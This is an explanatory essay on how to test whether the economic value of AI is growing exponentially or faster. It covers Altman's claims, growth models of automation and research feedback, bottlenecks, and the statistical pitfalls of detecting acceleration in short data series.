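# How to tell whether the economic value of AI is growing exponentially or faster

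## What the claim says and what would count against it

Some AI leaders expect the economic value of AI to grow super-exponentially, meaning that its growth rate will itself keep rising. Most new technologies grow fast for a while and then slow down. Companies now spend heavily on chips and data centres for AI, and whether that spending makes sense depends partly on how the value of AI grows as the systems improve.

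The best-known version comes from Altman (2025), chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. His short essay *Three Observations*, from February 2025, lists three regularities in the economics of AI:

1. The intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it, chiefly computing power and data.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
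3. The value of "linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature".

Because of the last of these, he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

### Kinds of growth

The growth rate of a quantity V is the change in its natural logarithm per unit of time. On a log chart, where each step up the axis multiplies V by the same factor, the growth rate is the slope of the line. Exponential growth has a constant growth rate and makes a straight line, while super-exponential growth has a rising growth rate and makes a line that bends upward. Exponential growth can be faster than super-exponential growth. For example, a business that triples every year is growing exponentially, while an economy that grows by 2%, then 3%, then 4% is growing super-exponentially over those years.

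One equation covers the main cases:

dV/dt = kV^(1+e)

Dividing both sides by V gives a growth rate of kV^e. If e = 0, the growth rate is the constant k and growth is exponential. If e is below 0, the growth rate falls as V increases. If e is above 0, the growth rate rises with V and growth is hyperbolic, with the solution reaching infinity after 1/(e × the initial growth rate) years. With an initial growth rate of 3% a year and e = 0.5, for example, V quadruples in 33 years, by which time it is growing at 6% a year. It reaches a hundred times its starting level in year 60 and infinity in year 67.

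Nothing in an economy becomes infinite, and people who use hyperbolic models know this. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares these models to exponential models of growth that actually follows an S-curve, which fit well until a limit starts to slow the growth. A hyperbola can likewise fit real growth for a while and then stop fitting.

Ord also distinguishes super-exponential growth from growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, which the equation above does not. He calls growth super-exponential only if it eventually overtakes every exponential, so the growth rate must pass every fixed level. A growth rate that keeps climbing from 3% towards 6% but never passes 6% does not qualify, because steady 7% growth eventually overtakes it. Growth can also be super-exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. If monthly growth rose in even steps of 10%,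 20%, 30% and so on, the quantity would follow exp(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. So a rising growth rate is not enough to show that growth is hyperbolic.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets an even stricter condition for AI technology itself. As the level of technology rises, the growth rate has to keep rising in proportion, which means that e stays above zero in the equation above. This rules out a temporary speed-up and some curves that meet Ord's definition.

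These definitions all concern the long run, but the data cover only a few years. Ord concludes that nobody can use returns over a finite period to confirm or rule out an eventual blow-up without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. Data can, however, show whether a growth rate kept rising over a stated period.

### From resources to value

Altman's claim is about how value changes with intelligence, not time, so it has to be translated into a claim about growth over time. If R is resources and I is intelligence, his first observation, taken literally, is I = ln R. If value follows a power law, V = R^a, then the exponent a is an elasticity, the percentage change in value that goes with a 1% change in resources. With a = 0.5, ten times the resources yield about 3.2 times the value.

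Since R = exp(I), the power law is equivalent to V = exp(aI), which is only exponential in intelligence, however large the constant a is. For value to be super-exponential in intelligence, a must rise as R grows, so that each tenfold increase in resources multiplies value by more than the previous one did.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines the related question of whether the elasticity of AI capability with respect to computing power changes with scale. Its best guess is that the elasticity hardly changes, because the relationship between capability and computing power has looked close to a straight line on logarithmic axes over many orders of magnitude. There are no direct estimates, and the paper calls for data from after 2024. If the guess is right, an increase in a would have to come from how value responds to capability.

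The conclusion about investment depends on something else. Suppose $10 billion of resources yields $100 billion of value. We can compare three made-up cases, with figures in billions of dollars.

| Resources | Value if a = 0.5 throughout | Value if a rises: 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | Value if a = 1.2 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 316 | 200 | 1,585 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 794 | 25,119 |
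| 10,000 | 3,162 | 6,310 | 398,107 |

With a = 0.5, value more than triples at every step. Yet at $1 trillion of resources value only equals cost, and each dollar beyond $250 billion adds less than a dollar of value. In the middle case value is super-exponential in intelligence, as Altman claimed, but a trillion-dollar investment still loses money. In the right-hand case his claim about value is false, because a is constant, but his conclusion holds because every extra dollar returns more than the one before, at least until the amounts exceed the size of the world economy. Investment therefore depends on whether a is above 1. Large growth in value is not enough, and neither is a rising a that stays below 1. At exactly 1 the return per dollar stays the same, so spending can go on if it pays at the start.

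Falling costs make this condition easier to meet. The threshold of 1 applies when a dollar buys a fixed amount of resources. If the tenfold yearly fall in cost applied to everything AI companies buy, tripling the budget each year would mean thirty times the effective resources, and value would keep pace with spending at any a above about 0.32. That would be a reasonable argument for continued investment, but it depends on falling costs and doesn't require super-exponential value.

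OpenAI's more recent wording is weaker. *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) says that more capable models increase the value that work creates, and that the resulting adoption brings in revenue. Any value of a above zero fits that claim.

### Intelligence has no natural unit

Whether a curve is linear, exponential or faster than exponential depends on the scale of its axes, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence. The computer scientist Ed Felten showed the problem with chess in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). Elo ratings are set so that a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64% against that opponent on average. Chess computers had gained about 50 Elo points a year for decades, which is linear progress. But exponentiating every rating gives a second system that predicts the same results, and on that scale progress was exponential. Felten preferred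 Elo because chess officials had chosen it for human players long before the argument about AI began.

A reader objected that only the ranking of players is real and any number attached to it is arbitrary. Felten agreed that this was arguably right for chess, but said that many other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in recognising images. Even these tasks can be measured in more than one way. Ord points out that as a system becomes perfectly reliable, its share of correct answers rises to 100% while its average time between failures goes to infinity.

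The same freedom affects Altman's claim. If V = exp(I²), value is super-exponential in I, but if we measure intelligence by J = I² instead, the same value is exponential in J. His first observation sets the unit of intelligence as the logarithm of resources, which makes the claim a testable statement about a. The test is difficult because "resources" combines chips, data and computing power for running the models, and outsiders see only part of each.

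Time and money have agreed units, which is why it is easier to test the growth of value over time. The two versions are linked by a simple relation:

growth rate of V = a × growth rate of R

If R grows at a steady rate, intelligence in Altman's sense rises in a straight line, and the growth rate of value rises exactly when a does. If R does not grow steadily, one version of the claim can be true while another is false. Suppose a rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the yearly growth of resources slows from tenfold to threefold. The growth rate of value then drops from 1.15 to 0.99 in log terms, so the claim about intelligence is true even though value growth slows over time. If a instead stays at 0.5 and resource growth speeds up from threefold to tenfold, the growth rate of value roughly doubles with no change in returns.

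*Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, a November 2025 post on Windows on Theory, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power used in training doubles every six months. The post found no sign of a slowdown in investment at the time, but it notes that exponential growth in inputs gets exponentially harder to sustain. Any test over time therefore needs a data series for resources as well as one for value.

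### Which value

"Socioeconomic value" could mean at least three things: the revenue of companies that sell AI, the gains to users beyond what they pay, or the addition to gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy. These need not move together. Suppose the price of an AI service falls to a tenth and use rises fivefold. Users then get five times as much for half the money, so nominal sales (in current money) halve while real output (which leaves out price changes) rises fivefold. Reported growth in "AI value" can therefore vary widely depending on which measure is used.

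### Are there diminishing returns to intelligence?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, has long doubted that improvement can feed on itself. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he argued that science makes only linear progress although the number of scientists grows exponentially, because scientists make the easy discoveries first. He simulated a field with a fixed stock of possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random difficulty, and had researchers take turns picking the best remaining ones. The first researcher scored 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. He did not base the random draws on data, and he granted that new fields keep opening up.

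Altman's first observation, however, also describes linear progress from exponential inputs, so the sceptic and the enthusiast agree on that point. They disagree about how intelligence translates into value and whether intelligence can keep rising. In March 2026 Chollet argued that it has an upper bound. The economist Noah Smith, on the blog Noahpinion, quotes Chollet's comparison of improving intelligence to "making the ball rounder", where past some point further polishing barely matters. Smith also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that in many fields, such as forecasting elections, chance limits how far error can fall and trained people are already near that limit. The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel gives a more everyday version of the worry in *When will language models be good enough?* (2026). He recalls the years before the Boeing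 747, when airliners kept getting faster and people expected that to continue.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, gave an early reply in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that the range of human ability does not limit what intelligence can do, just as the abilities of the cleverest chimpanzee did not show that nobody would reach the Moon. Against the idea that bottlenecks always make growth linear, he pointed out that world GDP has kept growing exponentially. This is a good argument against that idea, but it does little to support super-exponential growth, which would have to be faster than the steady exponential growth he cites.

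Smith replies that value can grow a lot even if machines never become much cleverer than people. Companies can run as many copies of an AI system as their computers allow, use it to collect a factory's unwritten know-how, and perhaps find regularities too complicated for a human to hold in mind. He adds that output will not explode to infinity. His argument makes a large value of *a* more plausible but gives no particular reason for *a* to rise.

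A system that fails most of the time is worth little, so better reliability can raise its value sharply at first, but the gains shrink as failures become rare. If a job has 20 steps that must all go right, a system with 90% reliability per step finishes the job 12% of the time. At 99% it finishes 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 98%. The first tenfold cut in errors multiplies the completed jobs by nearly seven, and the second by only 1.2. The value from a single job therefore follows an S-curve. For total value to grow super-exponentially, each advance has to open up new work that is worth proportionally more than the last advance did, and keep doing so. That may happen for some years, but it is an empirical question that none of the arguments above settles.

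### What would refute each version

A fair test of the claim specifies in advance the kind of value, the period and the smallest rise in the growth rate that would count as faster-than-exponential growth. Different evidence would count against each version of the claim.

- Value is super-exponential in intelligence. This fails if a stays flat or falls over several successive tenfold increases in resources. Slower growth of value over time does not refute it if the growth of resources slowed too.
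- Value grows super-exponentially over time. This fails if the growth rate is constant or falling over the stated period, even if it is enormous.
- Growth is hyperbolic. A particular fitted curve fails when its date for infinity passes, or well before that if the growth rate levels off. The general idea that growth might yet turn hyperbolic survives any finite run of data, which is a reason to give it little weight as a forecast.
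- Investment can keep growing exponentially. This fails when an extra dollar of resources, at current prices, brings in less than a dollar of value. It can fail while value is still growing at a rate that would be remarkable in any other industry.

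## What could make the growth of value speed up

Several things could raise the growth rate of AI's value, but only some would keep it rising. Most published arguments fit one of five hypotheses: steady growth from growing inputs, a feedback loop in research, capital that replaces labour, a succession of new markets, and bottlenecks. More than one may be true. The hypotheses imply different paths for revenue, prices, productivity and incomes, so data on these can favour some over others.

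### Steady growth from growing inputs

The simplest hypothesis is that resources grow at a steady rate and the elasticity of value with respect to resources, a, stays constant. If so, value grows exponentially for as long as companies can keep increasing resources at that rate.

Automation does not have to speed up growth. Machines have taken over one kind of work after another since the Industrial Revolution, yet income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870 (Davidson, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, 2021). *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) offers an explanation. In its model, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Automated goods become cheap, and spending shifts towards the tasks that people still do. In the long run output grows at a steady rate, which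 is 2% a year in the paper's simulation. The capital share (the part of income that goes to owners of capital) levels off at about a third, even as the automated share of tasks approaches 100%. The result depends on the strong assumption that automation is the only kind of technical progress. If the machines themselves also improve, either growth or the capital share tends to rise.

### A feedback loop in research

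Economists often describe technical progress with an idea equation:

dA/dt = S^λ A^φ

Here A is the level of technology and S is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects new discoveries. If φ is negative, each advance makes further progress harder. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

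growth rate of A = S^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, technology needs more and more research to keep growing at the same rate. Growth is steady when the top and bottom of the fraction rise at the same rate, so A then grows at λ/(1−φ) times the growth rate of S. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses λ = 1 and φ = −2, so research effort has to grow by 3% a year for technology to grow by 1%. Growth may have been steady for so long because the number of researchers has kept rising while ideas have become harder to find.

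AI could add to research effort while growth remains exponential. If AI takes over a fixed fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, scientists can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and effective research grows faster than the number of scientists. Aghion and colleagues show that technology then grows at a higher but still constant rate.

The outcome can be different if AI systems do all the research. S then depends on output, because a richer economy can build more computers. Better technology in turn makes the economy richer. Davidson argues that a similar loop operated for most of human history. More ideas led to more output, which supported more people, who had more ideas, and growth sped up over thousands of years. The loop broke in the richest countries around 1880, because families began to have fewer children as they became richer. AI systems could restore it by taking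 the place of the extra people.

Such a loop does not guarantee acceleration, because ideas also get harder to find. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition for explosive (super-exponential) growth in a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the diminishing returns to research.

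The arithmetic is easiest with a single research sector. Suppose that machines do all the research, and that output rises by 1% and the economy reinvests the gain. The extra research eventually raises technology, and output with it, by λ/(1−φ) per cent. The extra capital raises output by α per cent, where α is capital's weight in production. If the two add up to more than 1, each round of reinvestment brings a larger gain than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put λ/(1−φ) at 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, which leaves two cases:

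- With α at about a third, close to its present level, the sum is 0.65. Each round brings a smaller gain than the last, so automating research alone does not produce explosive growth.
- With α at 0.7, because machines have also taken over much of ordinary production, the sum is 1.02 and growth is explosive.

Research on computing has much higher returns than 0.32. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in their survey of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, that the efficiency of semiconductors has doubled about every 18 months while the number of people working to improve them has grown only a fifth as fast, which implies a ratio of about 5. For software the ratio appears to be above 1. This is probably why the simulation by Davidson and colleagues gives a more dramatic result, reaching infinite growth within six years when AI takes over all software research and 5% of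 the work in other sectors. The high ratios are uncertain. They ignore any help that the chip and software industries got from progress elsewhere, and research may also need data from real use, which computing power cannot replace.

Even if the condition fails, a temporary surge is still possible. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The combined capacity of these chips has doubled about every ten months. Research output could therefore jump for some years and then slow as ideas became harder to find. The surge could be smaller because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Companies may also invest less if each invention becomes obsolete before it earns back its cost.

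### Capital that replaces labour

Growth could also speed up if machines did ordinary work, including making more machines, even if they did no research.

How far this goes depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which is the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour that firms use when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. Suppose that capital and labour start out equally important, and capital grows a hundredfold while the workforce stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, output almost doubles, and no amount of capital could more than double it. With an elasticity of 1, output rises tenfold, and with an elasticity of 2 it rises thirtyfold. Growth in capital alone can keep output growing indefinitely if the elasticity is above 1, but the shortage of workers eventually limits output if it is below 1. Today's elasticity is probably not above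 1, so the hypothesis is that AI will raise it.

In the extreme case, machines can do everything that people do. Output then grows at roughly this rate once machines outweigh human workers:

growth rate of output = growth rate of A + sA − δ

In this equation, A is a machine's yearly output as a fraction of its cost, s is the share of output that the economy invests and δ is the share of machines that wear out each year. With fixed technology, A stays the same, so if A = 0.5, s = 20% and δ = 5%, output grows by 5% a year indefinitely. This is faster than today but still exponential. If A instead rises by 5% a year, growth starts at 10% and reaches 20% after about 14 years, when A has doubled. Aghion and colleagues call this super-exponential growth a Type I explosion. Their Type II explosion is hyperbolic growth, which a research loop can produce.

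Natural resources weaken the effect. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land and other fixed resources receive 5% of income, about the most they receive today. Automation would raise the capital share from 33% to 95%. If technology improved by 1% a year, long-run growth would rise from about 1.5% to 20% a year. The growth rate would rise during the transition, which could take years, so the data would look super-exponential until growth settled at 20%. An early model by the economist Robin Hanson, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, has a similar jump, from 4.3% a year before machine intelligence is widely used to around 40% afterwards.

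### New markets in succession

AI could also gain value in steps, as systems become good enough to write marketing copy, for example, or reliable enough to be trusted with a company's accounts. Each of these abilities opens a new market with its own S-curve, and total growth speeds up whenever a large new market starts growing quickly.

In a made-up example, AI companies earn $10 billion a year from a market that has stopped growing. A new capability then opens a second market with a ceiling of $100 billion a year, where sales start at $0.1 billion and at first grow at a rate of 1.5 a year in log terms. The growth rate of total revenue, also in log terms, starts at about 1% a year and climbs to 6%, 24%, 62% and 79% over the next four years, then falls to 46%, 15% and 4%. Data through year four would show four years of super-exponential growth, although total revenue is a single S-curve added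 to a constant $10 billion.

A long series of such markets can produce any of the main growth patterns. If each market is ten times as large as the last and they arrive at equal intervals, total revenue fluctuates around an exponential trend. For revenue to grow faster than exponentially, the markets have to arrive at shorter and shorter intervals, or each has to be larger than the last by a growing factor.

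Growth models contain similar spurts. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which 30-year periods of automation alternate with 30-year periods without any, and growth rises and falls in turn. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that a short burst of automation could likewise raise output enormously for a while as the economy moves to a higher level. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) explains why automation might arrive unevenly. Work that machines already do generates data, which makes the machines better at that work and at similar work. A few closely linked sectors can therefore automate quickly while the rest of the economy still depends mostly on people. Data from the fast sectors would look like the start of a general take-off, and it could take a long time to find out whether it was.

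### Bottlenecks

Growth could also slow while AI keeps improving. The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that when productivity rises quickly in some sectors, their share of the economy often shrinks because their prices fall. Overall growth then depends more and more on the sectors that improve slowly. Aghion and colleagues give the example of computers, which have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while economic growth has not sped up.

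Jones and Tonetti call the slow tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Suppose that some tasks make up a share s of the economy, that σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and that AI becomes infinitely productive at those tasks and no others. If σ is below 1, output still rises only by a finite factor:

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so with σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. By a rough estimate, a third of GDP pays for cognitive work. If AI did all of that work with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth with σ = 0.3, rise by half with σ = 0.5, and more than triple with σ = 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists know only roughly and which AI could change. *GATE* (2025), a detailed model of AI automation, uses one fixed number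 for how well AI can replace human workers, although according to its documentation the real pattern is probably more varied and changes over time.

These calculations also hold the set of automated tasks fixed. When Jones and Tonetti let automation spread, growth speeds up at first, but slowly. If machines across the economy improve as fast as they have in US private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. In this second case, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks always do, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work.

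In the slower version of the model, an economy that will automate everything looks the same for the next 75 years as one that never will, so we couldn't tell them apart from GDP statistics alone in time to be useful. The model's historical estimates are also shaky, because Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines did in each period. If the true rate of automation was half what they estimated, machines' estimated minimum lead over people in yearly productivity growth falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

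Critics mostly accept that weak links exist but disagree about how long they will last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks this is the main reason AI company leaders expect much faster growth than economists do. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies to Jones and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones considers. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, growth becomes explosive even when tasks are strong complements, because data from each task helps machines take over more tasks and the economy keeps adding capital. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, does not rule this out either, but he claims that the large gains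 will arrive only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

### Arguments about explosive growth

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than about 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate, and so do Erdil and Besiroglu. This definition concerns the speed of growth, which is separate from whether growth is super-exponential.

No large economy has ever grown this fast, but Davidson points out that the growth rate has already increased about a hundredfold, from 0.03% a year around 5000 BC to 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. He considers 120 years of steady growth too little evidence to rule out another increase. For the near future, he gives more weight to the recent data, which are better and show no acceleration. The economists in the largest survey he found expected income per person to grow by about 2.1% a year to 2100.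 Their questionnaire did not mention advanced AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would expect if machines could do most work.

A second argument is that ideas are getting harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that this would not prevent explosive growth if AI could replace labour throughout the economy, because capital's weight in production would then be close to 1, well above the 0.68 that their model requires. They also show that explosive growth may not require technical progress. If AI systems can do the work of an average American worker at a cost of about $15,000 each, and the economy invests at least 20% of its output, the number of digital workers grows fast enough to push growth above 30%. The weakest part of this calculation is the $15,000 figure, which assumes software as efficient as the human brain.

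Land, energy and raw materials could also run short. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who argue this rarely say how fast growth would have to be for the shortage to matter. Trammell and Korinek note that humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth, so energy is unlikely to be a limit in principle, although building the equipment to capture it takes time. Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation more seriously. Governments could slow AI a great deal, but they would have to cooperate worldwide for a long time, while the cost of training AI systems keeps falling and the rewards for using them keep growing. Some buyers will also prefer human carers, teachers or athletes, which may sustain some spending on human work even after machines can do everything else.

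Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and gives it a 30% probability if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against confidence in that figure, because it comes from applying economic models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested. The disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is mostly about whether, and how soon, machines will take over nearly all tasks. Most of the standard models produce very fast growth if that happens, but not if a few essential tasks still need people.

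### What each hypothesis predicts

The table shows what each hypothesis implies for five kinds of data. Revenue means the sales of AI companies in current money, the quality-adjusted price is the price of a fixed level of AI performance, and labour productivity is output per hour worked. Some cells follow from the logic of a hypothesis rather than from a published forecast. Hypotheses that share a letter in a column predict the same thing, so that kind of data cannot distinguish between them.

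| Hypothesis | Revenue | Quality-adjusted prices | Labour productivity | Capital share | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing inputs | Constant growth rate | Steady fall (B) | Constant growth rate | Stable (E) | Steady growth (F) |
| Research loop | Growth rate keeps rising (A) | Fall speeds up | Growth rate keeps rising, after a delay (C) | Stable while only research is automated (E) | Growth rate keeps rising |
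| Capital replaces labour, with improving technology | Growth rate keeps rising (A) | Steady fall (B) | Growth rate keeps rising (C) | Rises towards 100% | Steady growth unless machines also do research (F) |
| New markets in succession | Growth rate rises for a few years, then falls; at first the same as A | Steady fall (B) | Growth rate rises, then falls back within years (D) | Rises during each spurt, then falls back | Comes in spurts |
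| Bottlenecks | Growth slows as spending shifts to other things | Steady fall (B) | Growth rate rises slowly, then falls back, possibly after decades (D) | Stable at first (E), then falls if some tasks always need people | Slows to the pace of the steps that people still do |

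## How to test whether a growth rate is rising

Several of these hypotheses predict different paths for the growth rate of AI's value. Telling them apart in a series of figures takes five steps:

1. Take the natural logarithm of every figure.
2. Subtract each logarithm from the next to get the growth rate for each period, and plot the growth rates over time.
3. Fit a straight line, log V = a + bt, and a curve, log V = a + bt + ct². In the second equation the growth rate rises by 2c every period, so a positive c means acceleration.
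4. Fit other shapes that could explain the same figures, including a hyperbola and an S-curve.
5. Refit every shape to the early part of the series only, and check how well it predicts the rest.

The plot in the second step is noisy. If each figure has a random error of about 10%, the difference between the logarithms of two neighbouring figures has an error of about 14 percentage points, because it contains both errors. Growth measured over four quarters has the same total error, but that is only about 3.5 points per quarter.

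These are the main shapes to compare, with T the date at which a hyperbola reaches infinity, K the ceiling of an S-curve and r its starting growth rate:

| Shape | log V | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | a + bt | b, constant |
| One exponential, then a faster one | Two straight lines that meet | Jumps once, then constant |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by 2c each period |
| Hyperbola | a − (1/e) log(T − t) | 1/(e(T − t)), which rises faster and faster |
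| S-curve | Nearly straight, then flat | r(1 − V/K), which falls to zero |

You can also estimate the exponent e in the hyperbola directly. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes plotting the logarithm of the increase in each period against the logarithm of the level, which gives a slope of 1 + e. This works for money, which has a true zero. The paper also applies the method to scores of AI ability and treats the slope as independent of the scale, which is a mistake because moving the zero point changes the slope. For example, the series 1, 2, 4, 8 doubles every period, but adding 10 to each number gives 11, 12, 14, 18, which grows by 9%, 17% and 29% and looks super-exponential.

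The fifth step is necessary because the quadratic always fits past data at least as well as the straight line, which is a quadratic with c = 0. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a good example. The researchers fitted eight curves to an early stretch of data, measured each curve's errors on the later points, then added one observation to the early stretch and repeated the process. They decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. They also left out single observations to see whether that changed which curve did best.

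### How much data the test needs

Suppose we have n equally spaced points, and each logarithm has an independent random error with standard deviation s. Let x be the time measured from the middle of the series. A constant and a straight line can imitate part of the curve x², so only the remainder, x² − (n² − 1)/12, tells us anything about c. The squares of this remainder add up to n(n² − 1)(n² − 4)/180 over the whole series, and dividing s² by that sum gives the variance of c:

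variance of c = 180s² / (n(n² − 1)(n² − 4))

With s = 0.1, roughly a 10% error in each figure, this gives:

| Quarters of data | Standard error of c | Rise per quarter in the growth rate that equals two standard errors | Rise needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0077 | 0.031 | 0.043 |
| 12 | 0.0027 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.0008 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The last column is larger because a true rise of exactly two standard errors would pass the test only about half the time.

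A rise of 0.031 each quarter is very large. Eight quarters contain seven growth rates, so a business that started at 0.20 a quarter would have to reach about 0.39, which means going from slightly more than doubling each year to nearly quintupling. The required rise is usually even larger, because analysts usually have to estimate s from the same eight points, which raises the threshold from 2 standard errors to about 2.6.

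Waiting for a longer series helps a lot, because doubling its length cuts the standard error to less than a fifth of its original size. More frequent data over the same period help much less. Replacing eight quarterly figures with 24 monthly ones lowers the standard error from 0.0077 to about 0.0043, and does so only if the monthly errors are independent.

Short series are even worse for forecasting. If we extend the curves fitted to the same eight quarters two years ahead, one standard error is a factor of about 1.2 in either direction for the straight line and 2.7 for the quadratic. People who fit curves to the same few points can therefore get very different forecasts without making an arithmetic mistake.

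### Lasting errors and convenient start dates

The formula assumes that each quarter's error is independent of the previous quarter's, which is rarely true of sales and output. If a company wins a big customer by luck, it still has that customer the next quarter, so the win raises all the later sales figures too.

If every quarter brings a random shock of 10% that never fades, the growth rate must rise by 0.038 per quarter to reach two standard errors with 8 quarters of data, by 0.019 with 12 and by 0.008 with 20. Extra years of data help much less than before. An analyst who uses the original formula on 12 such quarters will get a standard error less than half the true size. Steady growth will then appear to be speeding up or slowing down more than a third of the time, instead of the intended rate of about one time in twenty. It is safer to test whether the growth rates trend upward, because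 permanent shocks to the level are independent shocks to the growth rate.

Choosing the start date after looking at the chart can also mislead. A series that begins during a slump will seem to accelerate as sales recover. An analyst who runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 40% chance of at least one. Tests from ten start dates in one series share much of their data, so the chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

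### Steady growth that looks like acceleration

When companies grow at different constant rates, the growth rate of their combined revenue rises, even if the data are perfect. Suppose one company has revenue of $20 billion that triples every year, and another has $9 billion that grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue goes from $29 billion to $150 billion and then to $1,080 billion. It multiplies by 5.2 in the first year and by 7.2 in the second, although each company's growth rate is constant.

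The growth rate of a total is the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by their size. If each part grows at a constant rate, the fastest-growing part becomes a larger share of the total, so the average rises. It rises at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the parts' growth rates. Because a variance is never negative, the total's growth rate cannot fall, and it levels off once the fastest-growing part makes up nearly all of the total.

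An economy's growth rate can rise even if each part of the economy grows at a constant rate. Suppose AI makes up 0.1% of output and triples every year while everything else grows by 3% a year. Total output then grows by about 3.2% in the first year, 3.6% in the second and 4.7% in the third.

| Year | Growth of total output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% |
| 2 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 16.2% |

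By then AI makes up about 17% of the economy. Output has grown super-exponentially over these five years, but AI's growth has never sped up. Faster GDP growth therefore isn't enough to show that the value of AI is growing super-exponentially. We would need to test the AI part separately.

Tracking the best performer has a similar effect. If one company's models score 100 and gain 1 point a month, while a rival's score 90 and gain 2, the top score gains 1 point a month for ten months and 2 points a month afterwards. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist applied this idea to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, as they were taking over the lead. Each company sped up once, but someone who follows only the leader could see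 two accelerations and expect a third.

Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* points out that a single change from slower to faster exponential growth also makes a log chart bend upward. It warns that super-exponential growth is common in financial markets, where it usually marks a bubble.

### Fitting a hyperbola to economic history

People have fitted hyperbolas to long historical series for decades. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted one to world population, and their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade, and a little over 8 billion people were alive when the date passed.

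David Roodman ran a more careful test in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He fitted a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Shocks carry forward in the model, which deals with the problem of lasting errors. He estimated the exponent e at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. The model's median date for output to become infinite was 2047. Roodman did not expect that to happen, and took the result as a sign that steady growth may be less stable than it looks. World growth has been slower since the 1970s than in the decades before, whereas on a hyperbola it would have sped up.

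In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, concluded that the evidence for hyperbolic growth was weak. Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, so the early figures combine rough guesses about population with an assumption that most people lived close to subsistence. Other estimates, including some based on archaeology, give different growth paths. The industrial era has good data, but its acceleration could be a single change from one growth rate to another.

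I find Garfinkel's criticism more damaging than a dispute over some bad numbers would usually be.

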